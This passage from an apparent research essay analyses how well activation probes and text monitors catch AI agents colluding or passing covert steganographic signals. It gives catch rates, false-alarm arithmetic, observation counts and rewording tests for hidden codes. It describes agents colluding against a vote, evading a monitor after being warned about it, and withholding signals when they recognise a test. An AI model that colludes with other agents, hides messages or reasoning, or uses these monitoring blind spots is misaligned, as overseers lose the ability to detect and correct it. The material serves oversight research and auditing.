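The second is to compare colluders only with agents that never received the instruction, because a probe can then succeed by detecting the instruction. The probe trained in the published way couldn't tell colluders from refusers. The study's best probe, trained with refusers among its innocent examples, told them apart perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model had read, this probe ranked colluders above refusers only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

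The third error is to conclude that text monitors are bad at reading text because a probe outperforms them. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the text monitors had little to find.

The table gives the share of all attempts that each monitor caught before the vote, with the threshold set so that 1% of innocent discussions raise an alarm.

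| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| Best reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Probe trained in the published way | 6% |
| Language models that read the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely, with extra innocent examples | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as innocent examples | 86% |

The probe that caught 45% of attempts is the most relevant to disposition. Its first version, trained only on agents that had the same instruction but made different decisions, caught 19%. Adding innocent examples from agents with no instruction to collude raised this to 45%. Adding more examples of agents that joined the collusion made little difference to the simpler versions of this probe.

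A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high when collusion is rare. If one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion, only about 8% of the best probe's alarms are real at that rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe catches 70% of attempts, and about 41% of its alarms are real (author's calculations). Measuring such a low rate takes many innocent discussions. Even 3,894 of them produce only about four false alarms at the 0.1% setting.

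The thresholds also failed to carry over to new tasks. When the researchers moved the best probe between the committee task and a code-review task, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. Warning the agents about the monitor and telling the colluders to evade it reduced the share caught from 87% to 55% in one version of the test. All of these colluders had been instructed to collude. On published examples of collusion that arose without instructions, the probe did no better than guessing.

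The second error can also affect tests of covert signals. An auditor checking a detector should include pairs of models that know a code but don't use it. PoPLi measures what the partner does, so it should give such pairs a score near zero, though Denamganaï didn't include that condition.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose the agent signals once in 1,000 actions, and the auditor has a perfect test for a signal. The chance that *n* independent observations include no signal is 0.999ⁿ. To bring it down to 5%, the auditor needs

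n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 observations. The table gives the number for other rates, and for a test that recognizes only 45% of signals (author's calculations).

| How often the agent signals | Observations with a perfect test | Observations with a test that recognizes 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 actions | 29 | 66 |
| Once in 100 | 299 | 665 |
| Once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,656 |
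| Once in 10,000 | 29,956 | 66,571 |

The observations also have to be relevant, because an agent that signals only to cover for an attack won't signal during routine work. Suppose that only 100 of the 3,000 observations involve an action that the agent might want covered. If the auditor finds no signal in those 100, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent signals on at most about 3% of such occasions (author's calculation).

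Running more tests won't reveal a signal that the agent never sends during testing. Its signaling rate in the tests will be zero if it recognizes them and withholds the signal, or if it signals only in a situation they don't include. The formula also assumes that the observations are independent, but 3,000 tests with the same blind spot will all miss the signal for the same reason.

Logs of real work reduce this problem because they contain the situations in which a signal would matter. An auditor can replay a logged moment long afterwards, when the agent can no longer change what it sent. But the replay has to reproduce the original behavior. In Denamganaï's markets, the partner's most frequent response to the unchanged prompt matched its logged action in 84% of the earlier cases and 92% of the later ones.

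### Matching the test to the message

For a one-bit signal, the auditor should start with outputs where a signal could have changed the monitor's rating, such as those where it rated a harmful action as harmless. The auditor can have a trusted model reword the agent's output, then give both versions to that monitor and to another developer's monitor. If only the first monitor rates the reworded version as more suspicious, it probably reacted to a code in the original wording. If its rating stays the same, it may have misjudged the action without any signal, or the code may be in the output's substance. Twenty such cases would take 920 responses if each needed the 46 that Denamganaï used per message (author's calculation).

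This investigation starts after the harm, and only if somebody has discovered the action. To find a signal earlier, the auditor can run the same comparison on all outputs that accompany consequential actions, if there are few enough. A probe can help choose which outputs to compare, but its false alarms make it poor evidence by itself.

Hidden reasoning is easier to detect in use because a model that depends on it has to use it repeatedly. If the model hides steps in one out of ten hard problems, a test of 29 such problems has a 95% chance of including at least one with hidden steps. The auditor also knows the right answers, so the steganographic gap is easy to measure.

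*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* describes a different test, which Anthropic has used for reasoning that a model may have learned to encode during reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewords the trained model's reasoning, then trains one copy of the base model on the original texts and another on the reworded texts. If the first copy performs better, the rewording may have removed something useful.

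Both outcomes are hard to interpret. Rewording may have deleted ordinary steps of the argument, which would produce a difference even if nothing was hidden. The copies may also fail to learn a code that the trained model uses well, in which case the test would show no difference even though the code is real. The steganographic gap avoids this second problem because the suspected model reads its own text and no other model has to learn the code.
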